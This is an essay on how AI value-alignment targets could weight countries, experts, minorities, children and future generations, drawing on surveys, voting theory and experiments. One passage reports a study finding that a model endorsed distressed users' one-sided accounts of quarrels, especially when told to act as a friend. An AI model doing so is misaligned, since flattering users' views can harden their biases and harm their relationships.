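In the European Parliament, no country has fewer than 6 seats or more than 96. Germany has 96 seats for roughly 84 million people, or about one per 870,000. Malta has 6 seats for a little over half a million people, or about one per 90,000, so a Maltese resident has nearly ten times the representation of a German one. Governments have settled the exact numbers by negotiation. In 2011, a group of mathematicians meeting in Cambridge proposed a formula that would give every country five seats and distribute the rest by population, up to the cap of 96. The second row of the table above uses a similar formula without a cap.

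One reason for a minimum number of seats is that a single seat can't be split between parties. If Malta had only one member, people who voted for other parties would have no Maltese member from the party they chose. Six seats leave room for several parties. A distributional target doesn't have this problem, because even a country with a weight of 0.01 percent contributes its full range of answers in the right proportions.

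The Parliament's seats are also part of a wider agreement. Member states agreed to them by treaty, and most EU laws also need the approval of the Council, where a qualified majority usually requires 55 percent of the states, representing 65 percent of the population. This gives citizens of large countries back some of the influence they lose in the Parliament. No such treaty supports the weights an AI developer assigns to countries. A developer that used the Parliament's formula would still have to explain to a German why a Maltese person's view of euthanasia should count ten times as much as their own.

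### Whom developers have asked

When developers have consulted the public, convenience has strongly influenced whom they asked. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles used to train a model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the team considered recruiting through advertisements, its own networks or AI affinity groups, and settled on a US sample as a manageable first step. The sample was meant to represent the country by age, gender, income and geography. But the organizers invited only people who said they had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because without this filter many people had submitted confused or off-topic statements.

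Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, then kept those that won enough support in both opinion groups their software had identified. They dropped both a statement that put the common good before individual liberty and one that put liberty first, because the groups disagreed. The remaining statements formed a point target. Anthropic trained a small model on it and found that the model was less biased on a test of social stereotypes than one trained on the company's own constitution, and just as helpful. According to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models.

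OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English. Each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best behavior is debatable. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of a model applying the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, deferred others and rejected the rest.

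About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people, and weighting the 19 countries equally would have given them about 5 percent of the total, so neither population nor counting by country explains their share. OpenAI acknowledged that no single default would satisfy everyone and said future work could define several defaults for different value systems.

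Anthropic has since run much larger surveys. Anthropic (2026) published answers that the polling company YouGov collected in late 2025 from 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States. The planned sample was about 1,000 people in most states and about 500 in several of the smallest. The national results weighted each state by its population, just as a person-equal world target would weight each country.

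For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. This covers far more of the world than the other exercises, but it reached only Claude users who chose to respond. Dai (2026) notes in *Who is the public?* that Claude users are generally positive about AI, while Americans as a whole are generally negative. Anthropic presents both surveys as ways to understand public opinion, and it has linked the American one to its policy proposals. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic also invited anyone to send questions about AI and promised to report what it does in response.

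### Disagreement within countries

Survey researchers dispute whether values differ more between countries or within them. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) examine this question for AI models in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They compared survey answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel with the answers that ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek gave to the same questions. They scored the average closeness of each person's answers to each model's from 0 to 1, then tested how well a person's country predicted that score, compared with 15 social characteristics such as education, income, religion and age.

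Country alone explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the model, which was about as much as all 15 social characteristics together, or more. Adjusting every country to the same social makeup hardly narrowed the gaps between countries, so those characteristics explain little of the difference between countries. Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least, a difference of 0.09. The largest gap within any one social characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians.

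This supports treating countries as meaningful groups, at least in Europe. But country and social characteristics together explained only 28 to 43 percent of the variation, so most of it was between people in the same country with similar social characteristics. For most models, country also mattered less on 21 questions about basic personal values than on the full set, which included trust in institutions, climate change and gay rights. National targets may therefore fit views on public controversies better than personal values.

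The scores measure how closely people agree with a model, so two countries with opposite opinions would get the same score from a model halfway between them. The study therefore doesn't directly measure how much of the world's disagreement lies between countries. Wightman and colleagues also left out population weights so that large countries wouldn't drive the results. That makes sense for a study that compares countries, but using the same approach to set a target would need its own justification.

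A training target that reflects the distribution of values within a country can preserve the disagreement there. But that disagreement weakens the claim that each nation has a single way of life that deserves protection, and arguments for extra weight depend heavily on that claim.

### Minorities, migrants and people who did not choose their government

Equal country weights protect small groups only if they have their own country. In the three-country example, the 10 million people of the smallest country have a third of the total weight. A minority of 10 million in the largest country has 0.24 percent, less than the 0.57 percent it would have if every person counted equally. The Kurds, who number perhaps 30 million or more and live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, have no country of their own, while Norway, with fewer than 6 million people, would get a full country's weight.

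Separate national targets can isolate minorities from people abroad who share their views. Muslims make up about a quarter of humanity, so they would supply about a quarter of a world target that counts everyone equally, but only 5 percent of a national target in a country where 5 percent of people are Muslim. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), which trains country-specific models to score answers, warns that national averages can hide internal minorities. Its tests counted preferences as country-specific only if they differed from those of a global model, and it cautions against treating these preferences as a country's authentic values. A designer who did so could caricature each country by leaving out the values it shares with others.

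It's unclear which country's target a migrant should get. Language is a poor guide. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that when a prompt names no country, chatbots tend to assume a legal system that matches the prompt's language, and that Chinese prompts reliably lead to answers based on China's institutions. Someone who asks in Chinese about a tenancy in Toronto may get the wrong law. Location is a better guide for legal questions, but a developer can't infer from it whose values a Turkish family in Berlin shares. In Wightman and colleagues' data, people with a non-Western migration background agreed with the models only slightly less (by about 0.007) than people with a Western one, so where people live may be a better guide to their values than where their families came from. Letting users choose their own target would avoid the need to guess.

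The argument from self-determination is weakest where people cannot choose their government. Peter and Devlin would give local democratic institutions control of the voting chatbot, but many countries lack such institutions. OpenAI reports that governments around the world want to build "sovereign AI" with the company, but what a government wants from a model may differ greatly from what its people want. OpenAI's rules forbid using its models for persecution or mass surveillance anywhere, and they require ChatGPT to tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons. Those rules would protect a dissident better than a national target based on answers that people gave under pressure would.

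Equal country weights would limit the damage that one large authoritarian state can do to a world target. The 20-point shift in Chinese answers considered earlier would move the world share by about 0.1 points instead of more than 3. But 30 states with very small populations, under similar pressure, would together move it by about 3 points.

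## The case for giving experts more weight

Counting people equally and counting countries equally both ignore how much a person knows about the question. Someone who has studied vaccines for thirty years gets no more weight than someone who believes a rumor about them. Supporters of giving experts more weight think this is a mistake, at least where knowledge or careful reasoning makes a better answer more likely.

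### Factual mistakes and majorities that exclude people

Many questions about values depend partly on facts. Two parents who care equally about liberty and public health may disagree about a vaccine requirement only because one of them is wrong about the side effects. A distributional target, which is meant to preserve differences in values, would also preserve disagreements like this one that come from a factual mistake.

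Factual mistakes are common. In their position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) cite surveys in which people in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated and overestimate extreme poverty. They also argue that people say they want an accurate AI but, when rating particular answers, reward those that fit what they already believe.

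Majorities have also endorsed excluding other people. In a 1958 Gallup poll, about 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. A model trained to match that distribution would have disapproved nearly every time. Kazeev and Phan give present-day examples, including majority rejection of homosexuality across much of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, and majority support in several countries for executing people who leave Islam.

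Kazeev and Phan want developers to train AI for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call this a floor and say it reflects people's aspirations for the AI they would want. Above it, a model could adapt to local conventions and to real trade-offs, such as the one between growth and conservation. Their argument supports ruling out some answers, but not giving anyone's views more weight.

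The philosopher Jason Brennan argues for unequal votes in *Against Democracy* (2016), which defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He starts from juries. Jurors who ignore the evidence and convict out of spite wrong the defendant, however many of them agree. Elections also impose results on people who cannot refuse them, so Brennan thinks citizens have a right to competent decisions there too. On this view, a vote is power over others, and a society may limit that power when people use it badly. The same reasoning would apply to choosing target values for a model that advises hundreds of millions of people, because the mistakes the model reproduces harm others.

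### Which experts, and what they would do

Epidemiologists are experts on facts. The expertise of psychiatrists and judges combines factual knowledge with trained judgment about how to treat people. Moral philosophers have spent years studying arguments about right and wrong, but people disagree about whether that makes them experts on the answers.

A designer could give any of these experts extra weight, let them veto some answers, or have them inform the public before it answers. Suppose 30 percent of the public and 5 percent of the relevant experts hold a mistaken view. Giving the experts 20 percent of the total weight lowers the view's share of the target only from 30 to 25 percent. The experts would need 80 percent of the weight to bring it down to 10 percent. Extra weight therefore does little to remove an error unless the experts get so much that the public hardly counts.

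A veto removes the view completely. If the designer then scales up the remaining answers proportionally, the total variation distance between the target and public opinion equals the share removed, here 0.30. Informing the public changes the target only as much as people change their minds.

### The log-odds rule

A mathematical result does support unequal weights for one kind of question. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group answering a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each member $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of being right, the members judge independently, and yes and no are equally likely to be right beforehand. The group is most likely to be right if it takes a weighted vote in which each member's weight is proportional to

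$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplying the odds. A yes from a judge who is right 90 percent of the time multiplies the odds of yes by 9, while a yes from a judge who is right 60 percent of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the first judge counts about 5.4 times as much as the second. It takes six of the weaker judges saying no to outweigh one stronger judge saying yes, because $1.5^5$ is about 7.6 and $1.5^6$ is about 11.4. Someone who does no better than a coin toss gets a weight of zero.

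Shapley and Grofman describe a group with two members who are right 90 percent of the time and three who are right 60 percent of the time. If one of the stronger members decides alone, the group is right 90 percent of the time. A simple majority vote lowers this to 87.7 percent. Weighting each vote by the member's log-odds of being right raises it to 92.7 percent, because the two stronger members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't. This gain depends on the members making their mistakes independently; if the two stronger members had learned the same mistakes and always gave the same answer, no rule could do better than 90 percent.

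To use the formula, a designer must know each $p_i$ or, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes, estimate it from data. Shapley and Grofman suggest using track records, such as scores on exams or on predictions of the gold price. That works for factual experts, but nobody has a set of correct answers for scoring people's judgments about euthanasia or about how to weigh freedom against security.

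Another suggestion is to let the experts rate one another. In the model from *Towards Group Learning* (2022), judges estimate an expert's competence by how often they expect to agree with that expert. On a question of values, this would give the most weight to people who share the raters' values.

Shapley and Grofman's last suggestion is to define the right answer as whatever a majority of a very large population would choose. If the population splits 60 to 40, this definition makes everyone in the majority competent and everyone in the minority incompetent. Weighting people by that measure would push the majority's share above 60 percent and turn the distributional target into a point target. Under the distributional target, neither side is mistaken, so there is no right answer to measure $p$ against.

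The rule doesn't suit a distributional target even when there is a right answer. A group can use it to settle on one answer, but a model that matches a distribution draws among several. The model's chance of giving the right answer is the weighted average of the $p_i$, which is highest when only the best judges count. With the log-odds weights for the five members as target weights, the model would be right about 83 percent of the time on average, compared with 90 percent if all the weight went to the two strongest members. For a question with a known right answer, a developer should train the model to give that answer.

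A designer can check whether people's judgments are consistent without knowing the right answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined ratings that people had given for training AI models. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Consistency doesn't show expertise, since a rater can be consistently wrong. But a moral expert whose answers change with the wording or order of the questions has a weak claim to extra weight.

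### Testing moral philosophers

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, point out that philosophers' intuitions would have to be both different from other people's and better for philosophers to count as moral experts. Several experiments have tested whether irrelevant factors affect philosophers' intuitions less than other people's.

The best-known studies use the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a bystander diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In the Push case, the bystander saves the five by pushing someone into its path. People who see Push first are more likely to judge the two cases alike. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order affected philosophers about as much as other people.

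The order in which philosophers saw the cases also affected which principles they accepted afterward. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing a death as a side effect. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 46 percent after seeing Push first. When the experimenters arranged two pairs of cases to sway philosophers in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. Among people with a PhD who specialized in ethics or claimed competence in it, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

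Schwitzgebel and Cushman then designed a study in which expertise was more likely to make a difference. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Half the participants were told to consider other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 percent rated the two trolley cases alike when Switch came first, compared with 56 percent when it came second.

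Participants in the study also chose between a safe program and a risky one during a disaster. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the risky program when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32 percent did when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. Neither reflection nor familiarity with the problems reduced these effects. However, unlike in the earlier study, the order of the cases barely changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59 and 62 percent), so that part of the earlier finding is less secure.

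Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects and found that philosophers did slightly better than laypeople. In one case, a man could divert a shark from five swimmers toward a single fisherman. Describing this as saving the five or as killing the fisherman changed laypeople's answers but had no significant effect on philosophers'. Philosophers were still influenced by whether outcomes were described as people being saved or people dying, and the overall difference between the groups across the five cases was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that the shark result would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

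These experiments are fairly strong evidence against giving philosophers' verdicts on puzzle cases extra weight. They don't show that philosophers judge worse than others, and they hardly test the skills philosophers train most, such as finding a hidden assumption or a consideration everyone else has missed. A developer can use those skills without counting philosophers' votes more heavily. For example, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria that *MoReBench* (2025) uses to judge how well language models reason about moral questions.

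### Clinicians and lay raters

Professional experts have a better claim. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied when OpenAI's GPT-5.6, replying to people in distress, endorses the user's own account of what happened or who is to blame. Such endorsement can harden a one-sided view of a quarrel. Two clinically trained raters scored 60 replies, and 94 American adults without such training scored a pool that included those 60. By majority vote, the lay raters identified only 18 of the 30 endorsements that both experts had marked.

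The model endorsed users' accounts more when told to act as a friend than as a therapist, but lay raters found its responses in both roles about equally helpful. Training on lay preferences alone would therefore do little to discourage endorsement. However, thirty instances is a small sample, and the experts often disagreed with each other about endorsement, with an agreement score of 0.40, where 1 is perfect.

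Experts can disagree much more than this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. Although they first spent 90 minutes learning to use the scale in the same way, the reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight criteria. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about attention disorders.

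Interviews showed that the three psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another worried that a cold but safe reply would drive the user away. The third wanted attention to culture and an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 for how they handled the AI's limits. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 on this criterion, the third almost always gave a 2. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

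Larger panels give steadier averages. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counseling sessions. The reliability of a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on most criteria, compared with about 0.8 for averaged ratings, though the second figure is a rough estimate because not every expert rated every session. A steady average can still hide a split between schools of thought, so a designer who gives psychiatrists extra weight should use the distribution of their answers, just as with the public's. The designer should also recruit many more than three psychiatrists.

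When experts and the public differ in taste, the difference isn't evidence that the experts are right. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) had trained writers and lay readers judge passages by people and by AI. The trained writers were 38.7 percentage points more likely to prefer the human passages. After the researchers trained the AI on particular authors' books, the gap shrank to 6.7 points and both groups preferred the AI's writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) also found that general readers' preferences follow a distinct pattern that random error does not explain. There is little reason to treat those preferences as mistakes when training a model to write for the public.

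### Estlund's objection

Even experts who know better may have no right to decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know more about them than others. But he denies that this knowledge gives them authority, and imagines a citizen replying, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a dietitian may know what a neighbor should eat but has no right to control the neighbor's diet.

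Estlund thinks a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably object to any particular list of the wise. Educated people may also share biases that nobody has yet identified, which could cancel the benefit of their knowledge. For example, the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so giving psychiatrists extra weight in the 1960s could have reinforced the prejudice that expert weights are supposed to correct.

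Brennan replies that epistocracy requires only that incompetent people lose their power over others, not that knowledge confer authority. This distinction matters little in a value target, because the weights sum to one and any weight taken from the uninformed goes to everyone else.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask how far such objections apply to AI. They think coercion is a more serious concern than authority, because an AI model seldom issues commands but can easily restrict what people do. For example, a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket if its user can easily shop another way, but if the assistant is the only practical way to shop, whoever chose its values is coercing the user. Giving experts more weight is therefore easier to defend for one chatbot among many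 than for a system nobody can avoid.

Steingrüber and Baum argue that this objection favors the public over experts only if its supporters can show four things: that an AI's values can coerce people, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic choice would justify it, and that experts could not prevent or justify it themselves. They find problems with each claim. Experts could prevent coercion by letting people choose among models with different values, and could try to justify their choices with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, which weighs each moral theory by how likely it is to be correct.

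Relying on the public also has problems. Someone has to justify the voting rules before anyone votes, and the values that everyone accepts may be too few to guide a model. A distributional target avoids the second problem because it needs no agreement, but it does so by keeping views that other people find intolerable. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that relying on either experts or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest several ways to combine them.

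### Dividing the work

One suggestion is to give some questions to experts and others to the public. This works well when a designer can separate the facts from the values. Kazeev and Phan report that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. That belief combines a factual claim about what punishment does to children with a view about parents' authority. A designer could train the model to follow the evidence on the factual claim and ask the public only about parents' authority.

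This division can't handle every case of exclusion, because someone may know all the relevant facts and still want to keep castes apart. Kazeev and Phan want their floor to rule such views out. But they also say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark, and they count a trade-off as legitimate when no benchmark settles it. Accuracy and honesty don't settle whether castes should mix, and lawfulness is an unreliable guide when the law discriminates. Ruling these views out takes a further moral premise, such as equal rights, which somebody has to defend openly.

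Steingrüber and Baum also suggest dividing the steps of a decision between experts and the public. For instance, experts could list the considerations that matter, and the public could decide how much each one counts. The three psychiatrists would probably have agreed on a list that included safety, engagement and culture, since their dispute was mainly about priorities. But the lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study overlooked some harms even though they had descriptions of what to look for, which suggests that lay raters would still miss some with a list. In mental health, clinicians should therefore identify the harms in particular replies, while patients have a say in what good support should achieve.

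Another version lets people offer their reasons and lets experts add others or veto some. But surveys rarely record reasons, and people can give the same answer for good or bad ones. If experts remove opposition to a vaccine requirement because many opponents believe a false rumor, they also exclude people who understand the evidence and object on grounds of liberty. Vetoing an answer is safer when the answer itself makes a false claim.

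Informing people before they answer avoids this problem, because those with good reasons for their answers can keep them. It also largely avoids Estlund's objection, since nobody's answers count for less. The experts still have some power because they choose what to explain, so opposing sides should be able to challenge the briefing.

Briefing a whole population is impractical, but a designer can brief a random sample or statistically estimate the result of briefing everyone. Brennan has supported one such estimate, called enlightened preferences. Researchers collect people's opinions, demographic details and answers to a factual quiz, then calculate how each group would have answered if its members had scored perfectly. In the target formula, the group weights $w_g$ stay the same and only the answer shares $P_g$ change. However, people who do well on quizzes differ from others in ways the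 survey may not measure, so some of the apparent effect of knowledge can come from those other traits. Briefing a sample costs more, but it produces answers that people actually hold.

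## The case for counting future people

However a designer weights or briefs the public, all the answers come from people who are alive now. A target that stays in use for a long time will also affect people who don't exist yet and so can't be asked about their values.

### The argument from affected interests

Many democratic theorists accept the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Ekeli points out in *Constitutional Experiments* that decisions about nuclear energy, biotechnology and natural resources can seriously affect later generations, who have no chance to influence them. The choice of a value target could also affect later generations. If AI systems trained toward the opinions of 2026 were still teaching children and advising governments in 2100, most people living with those systems would have had no part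 in choosing the systems' values.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asked whether AI should serve only the interests of people now alive or also those of people not yet born. Longtermists think improving the distant future is enormously important, so for them the unborn clearly count. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, expect future people to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one, and hold that each matters as much as anyone alive today.

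In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model*, Tännsjö (2007) argues that the all affected principle can never be satisfied. It requires everyone affected by a decision to take part in it, but today's decisions affect future people, who cannot take part. He thinks that including only the people who are available doesn't solve the problem, because it biases the decision in their favor.

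Tännsjö avoids this difficulty by denying that political decisions affect distant generations at all. Any major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a few centuries, no one alive would have existed under a different policy, so as long as their lives are worth living, none of them can complain that the policy made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Tännsjö still holds that careless disposal of nuclear waste can be wrong even if it wrongs no particular person, and he concludes that the living should look for the morally right answer instead of pretending to represent the unborn.

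This argument relies on a narrow sense of "affect". An AI system that serves as someone's teacher, doctor and adviser from birth affects that person in the everyday sense, even if a different system would have led to different people being born. The argument also does not apply to children already alive.

Theorists also disagree about whether anyone could legitimately speak for the unborn. Axel Gosseries has argued that present decisions govern future people but cannot be democratically legitimate toward them, because future people cannot authorize anyone to decide for them. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, disputes both claims and argues that a representative can sometimes be legitimate without authorization. Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, suggests judging would-be representatives by whether future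 people would accept them. This test is easier to apply to climate planning than to a value target, because whether people in 2150 would accept a proxy for their values depends on what those values turn out to be.

### Interests and opinions

These arguments mostly concern future people's interests, but a distributional target consists of opinions. People in 2150 will almost certainly have an interest in clean water and in not living beside leaking nuclear waste, but nobody knows what share of them will approve of euthanasia.

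Gabriel distinguishes what people prefer from what is good for them. He thinks people disagree relatively little about the main elements of well-being, such as health, shelter, education and social relationships. He also warns that preferences are an unreliable guide to what people deserve, because people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less.

A developer can protect future people's interests without giving them any weight in the target. It could train a model to mention long-term costs when a user asks about a pension reform, or to refuse to help with projects that would poison a river for centuries, no matter how many living people approve. John and MacAskill similarly propose requiring governments to publish a "posterity impact statement" for any law with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. To write one, a government would have to forecast the law's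 effects, but not how people in 2150 would vote on it.

Giving future people a share of the target does require a forecast of their opinions, or an invented substitute for one.

### How much weight the future would get

Suppose $w_F$ is the weight of future people and $P_F$ is the distribution of answers a designer attributes to them, while $P_L$ is the distribution among the living. The target is then

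$$P^* = (1-w_F)\,P_L + w_F\,P_F$$

and its total variation distance from the opinions of the living is $w_F$ times the distance between $P_F$ and $P_L$. With 8 billion living people and 80 billion future ones, all counted equally, the living hold 8/88 of the weight, or about 9 percent. The other 91 percent is a guess.

The table shows what this means for a question to which 60 percent of living people say yes. The lowest figure is the target's share of yes answers if the designer assumes that no future people would say yes, and the highest is the share if the designer assumes that all of them would.

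| Future people counted | Weight of the living | Lowest yes | Highest yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| A fixed 10% share for proxies | 90% | 54% | 64% |
| 12 billion, roughly the next century's births | 40% | 24% | 84% |
| 80 billion | 9% | 5% | 96% |
| 8 trillion, a thousand for each living person | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Under equal counting, then, surveys of the living become almost irrelevant as the time horizon lengthens, and whoever writes the forecast decides nearly everything.

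Reserving a fixed 10 percent of the weight for proxies, who answer on behalf of future people, means that a bad forecast can move any answer's share by at most ten percentage points. But the figure needs a justification other than equality, because if 80 billion future people share 10 percent of the weight, each of them counts one-ninetieth as much as a living person.

One possible defence is to count only people born while the target is in use. About 130 million babies are born each year, so counting everyone equally would give people born over the next seven years about 10 percent of the total weight. That share would suit a target used for a short time, but a designer would have to raise it for one meant to last longer.

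Another approach ties weight to what each person stands to gain or lose. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle allows, forbids or requires unequal votes, and Tännsjö thinks influence in proportion to stakes fits the principle's rationale best. A child born into a world run by a lasting AI system has a whole lifetime at stake, while a 90-year-old has a few years. Weighting by stakes would favor the young and the unborn, but it doesn't yield 10 percent either, and it doesn't solve the problem of forecasting their opinions.

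### Proxies in parliaments and governments

Democratic theorists have proposed several ways to represent future people. The political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested reserving some seats in parliament for representatives of future generations and having environmentalists elect them. He didn't say how many seats, so Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, assumed 5 or 10 percent for the sake of discussion.

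Ekeli objects that Dobson's plan gives environmentalists two votes each, although Dobson was willing to consider taking away their ordinary vote. Environmentalists also aren't the only people who care about posterity, and they have no special insight into questions such as public debt or pensions. Ekeli would instead let any third of the legislators act on behalf of future people, so that no group has a permanent claim to speak for them. If these legislators can make a plausible case that a law would seriously harm future people, they could delay it until after the next election or force a referendum on it.

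In a parliament, even 5 percent of the members can introduce bills, trade votes and persuade colleagues. Ekeli thinks the arguments and information that representatives of future people bring matter more than their votes. Giving future people a 10 percent share of a value target changes the average by a few points but gives their representatives no chance to bargain or persuade.

John and MacAskill would rely on people selected by lot. They propose permanent "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 citizens, who would serve for about two years, consult experts and advise the government on behalf of later generations. More speculatively, they suggest an upper house of parliament with the same purpose. Decades later, its successors could set the former members' pensions according to how well their decisions had turned out. Unlike a proxy who fills in a survey, the members would then have a reason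 to care how later generations judge their decisions.

Some countries have appointed an official instead. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. Neither office lasted, and John and MacAskill think this suggests that offices with a veto or similar powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government. Bodies with softer powers seem to last longer. Philosophy News lists examples in Finland, Wales, Singapore and Uruguay.

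### The Future Design experiments

Researchers in Japan have tested proxies in a program called Future Design. In 2014, a team at Kochi University of Technology arranged 180 students into groups of three, and the groups into chains of five generations. The first group in each chain could take 2,700 yen, or take 3,600 yen and leave every later group with 900 yen less to choose from. Each group had ten minutes to choose an amount and agree on how to divide it. In 35 of the 60 groups, the researchers asked one member to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, though that member was still paid out of the amount their own group took.

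Of the 35 groups with a proxy, 21 (60 percent) chose the sustainable option, compared with 7 of the 25 groups (28 percent) without one. The proxies also seem to have persuaded the other members of their groups, 54 percent of whom favored the sustainable option by the end of the discussion, compared with 28 percent of people in groups without a proxy. But there were only 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 60 independent groups.

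The result didn't carry over to Bangladesh. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2016), in *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society*, ran a similar game with 504 people, half from Dhaka and half from farming villages. In Dhaka, 13 of 42 groups with a proxy chose the sustainable option, compared with 12 of 42 without one. In the villages, 36 of 42 groups with a proxy chose it, compared with 31 of 42 without one. The proxy's overall effect was not statistically significant. Whether a group came from a village and how many of its members had acted generously in a separate game predicted its choice much better than whether it had a proxy.

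In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) used no proxy. They asked 42 people to imagine belonging to the next generation, state what they would want the present one to do, and then make their own decision. These people chose the sustainable option 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for 55 people who decided straight away. The evidence was weaker when the researchers compared individuals instead of single choices (p = 0.07). But the group that imagined the future happened to contain fewer generous people, so the raw difference may understate the effect.

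In all these games, everyone knew that later generations wanted more money. The experiments therefore test whether people will give weight to a known interest. They provide no evidence that a proxy can predict opinions about religion or punishment.

They also suggest a different use for proxies. Where the proxies worked, it was because they talked to people who then changed their own minds. A designer could copy this by having some members of a citizen assembly speak for later generations before everybody answers, or by adding the perspective-taking exercise to a survey. This would change living people's answers while still giving them all the weight.

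How much they would change is uncertain. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future, which for some parents was written as if by their own future child. The letters increased parents' empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity.

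### Children and their parents' votes

About 2.4 billion people are under 18, roughly 30 percent of everyone alive. Unlike future people, many of them already have opinions, but adult surveys leave them out. Under the population weights described earlier, all of a country's adults represent its children, including adults who have no children.

The demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving parents extra votes to cast on behalf of their children, now known as Demeny voting. Critics say this breaks the rule of one vote per voter. *What is an Ideal Election System?*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, replies that the vote belongs to the child and the parent only casts it. A proposal in Hungary would have given mothers one additional vote.

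In a value target, each child's weight would go to the child's parents. In a hypothetical country of 28 parents, 42 other adults and 30 children, 70 percent of the parents and 50 percent of the other adults support more spending on schools. If only adults count, support in the target is 58 percent. If the parents also answer for the children, support rises to 61.6 percent, and each parent counts about twice as much as another adult. The change is small because parents and other adults don't disagree much.

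Parents may not use the extra weight as intended, and it can change how other people vote. In Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo (2015), *Hearing the voice of future generations*, two members of each three-person group voted on how to divide money among the three, while the third, who stood for the future generation, had no vote. The researchers then gave one of the two voters a second vote to cast on the third person's behalf. Of the single-vote participants who had previously favored the future generation, half now voted for the present one. They may have felt that the future was now somebody else's responsibility. Kamijo and colleagues think that anyone planning such a system needs to consider these voters as well as the parents. If adults without children reacted the same way in a survey, the extra weight would benefit children less.

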